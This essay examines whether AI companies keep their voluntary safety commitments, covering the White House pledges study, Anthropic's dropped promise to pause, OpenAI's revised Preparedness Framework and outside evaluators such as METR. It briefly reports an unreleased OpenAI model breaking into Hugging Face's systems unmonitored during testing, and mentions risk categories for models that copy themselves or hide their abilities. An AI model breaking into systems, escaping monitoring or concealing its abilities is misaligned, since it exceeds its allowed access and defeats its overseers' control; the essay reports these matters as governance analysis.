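In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (a trained model's stored parameters). Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that all 16 companies had kept their promises.

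The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

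A company got a zero if the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a zero doesn't mean it broke its promise. This matters especially for model weight security, where 11 companies scored zero, because publishing the details of a security system can help attackers. The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three criteria, so the average couldn't have been higher than 21%.

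Half of the companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report security flaws. Their silence is harder to excuse here, because a reward works only if people know about it.

The high scores don't prove reliability either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that fitted a commitment's wording, even if the company was also doing something that contradicted the commitment. For example, the companies promised to work on "advancing privacy", which is so vague that almost any privacy measure would count. Only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they empowered their trust and safety teams, which weakens the argument that influential staff support safety promises.

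Anthropic's 80% score also didn't predict that the company would reverse its data default eight months after the study's cut-off. The study mostly measures what companies disclose, so it can't show what they would do if keeping a promise went against their interests.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies' own safety policies are a better test because some contain specific promises that could become very expensive to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards once a model crossed them.

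If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, likewise describes this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

By its own account, Anthropic mostly followed the first version but had a few lapses. In October 2024 it admitted, for example, that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

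In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it relaxed the requirement in the same month that it activated safeguards at that level for the first relevant models.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automating AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, without the promise to pause. A rewrite that large had probably taken longer than two weeks to prepare, but the company removed the promise while its models were getting closer to a threshold.

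Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by arguing that tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition".

These reasons are plausible. Anthropic says it rejected the option of keeping the promise in name only, by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. But it also says it recognised when it wrote the policy that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company, so it made the promise knowing about that difficulty.

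Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause if it thought this appropriate, but any company is free to do that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the ninth version and the fifth that year.

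Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, including systems that block dangerous requests about weapons. The promises it kept were ones it could meet at what it calls "reasonable costs". The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. This last view goes too far, given the safeguards Anthropic did introduce.

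In the Bayesian example, dropping the promise to pause is direct evidence about how the company treats safety promises. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the company treats data and safety promises alike, so the 2025 data change has raised their probability that it is a fair-weather company to 62.5%. If a fair-weather company is also three times as likely to drop the pause, that probability should rise to 83%. It would have reached 75% without the data change, so the data change adds only eight percentage points. The actual effect is probably smaller, because competition may have caused both reversals.

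### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Under the original rules, OpenAI wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI changed this in April 2025 and, according to Fortune (2025), would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

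OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). This weakens the framework, but OpenAI at least disclosed the condition in advance.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. That is partly true, since Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. But OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where its recent models had already reached medium risk. It said it would handle that risk partly through its terms of service, which it can change at any time.

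*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new framework "clearly better" overall but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is more encouraging. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. New monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

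These steps took OpenAI time and money, so they are better evidence than a statement of principles. But the company took them after an embarrassing breach, when even a company that keeps its commitments only when convenient might have done the same. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the escaped model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company can intend to keep a safety promise and still fail, which is less of a problem with a promise not to train on someone's chats.

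On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. In November the company published more specific rules. It now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35-second limit is easier to verify than a promise to take safety seriously, because an outsider with enough access could time it.

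In 2025, Google dropped a different kind of promise, the pledge in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons. It cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead the technology's development. Competition therefore played a part in the changes at all three companies.

### What makes a commitment hold?

Promises to business customers have held up best because those customers have contracts and bargaining power. Anthropic's promise to pause was backed by neither, since the policy was voluntary and no customer had paid for the promise.

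| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Who outside the company can check it | What discourages a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training on business data | The customer | Auditors, to a limited extent | Contracts and lost sales |
| Consumer training opt-out | Mainly regulators | Almost nobody | Bad publicity and lost users |
| White House pledges | Nobody | Researchers, using what companies publish | Bad publicity |
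| Voluntary safety policy | Nobody, unless a law also applies | Evaluators whom the company admits | Bad publicity and objections from staff |

Outside checks matter because people can't respond to breaches they don't know about. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments companies made to it. They recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it, and that governments write commitments precisely enough for others to verify.

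Advance notice also helps, but only if the people who get it have leverage. Publishers used the time before Meta's terms took effect to go to court. If the public had had a month's warning that Anthropic would drop its promise to pause, they could have done little except complain.

Laws can provide some of the enforcement that voluntary promises lack. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have started requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the California and EU rules. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, as a separate document. OpenAI could drop those practices much more easily than the ones the law requires.

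### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly to verify that the companies keep their safety commitments. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did, and the company acted on this promise within weeks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work.

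The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its results in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on redacted material. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also didn't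 have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

Even so, the public learned something it otherwise wouldn't have. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall speed-up was more than a factor of 2. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for AI research.

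METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the industry for this role. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models, though not cash. Its disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it can act independently, but six people can't watch everything in a company with thousands of employees.

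Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes, is harder to answer. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's earlier work with Anthropic didn't secure it access this time. If Anthropic expelled METR, people would probably notice, and the bad publicity might deter it. A contract giving METR access for a fixed number of years would be a stronger safeguard.

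OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in November. The assessors can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays could matter more than redactions, since a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

None of this tells users whether the companies honour training opt-outs, because the evaluators are looking at risks from the models.

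### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board and cannot directly hold its shares. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees more control over external reviews of its Risk Reports. They can now request a review, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must also brief them regularly.

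This should make it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer. The trustees' power to elect directors matters more, because they could in principle replace a board that kept weakening its safety promises. The trust doesn't depend on a customer noticing a breach or a regulator deciding to act.

But Anthropic granted the new review powers in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised twice more over the next ten weeks. The company's October 2026 filing to go public also allows for changes to the trust's own powers. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the trustees either accepted that change or couldn't stop it. They would be a more reliable check if Anthropic needed their consent to weaken the policy and had to publish their reasons for giving it.
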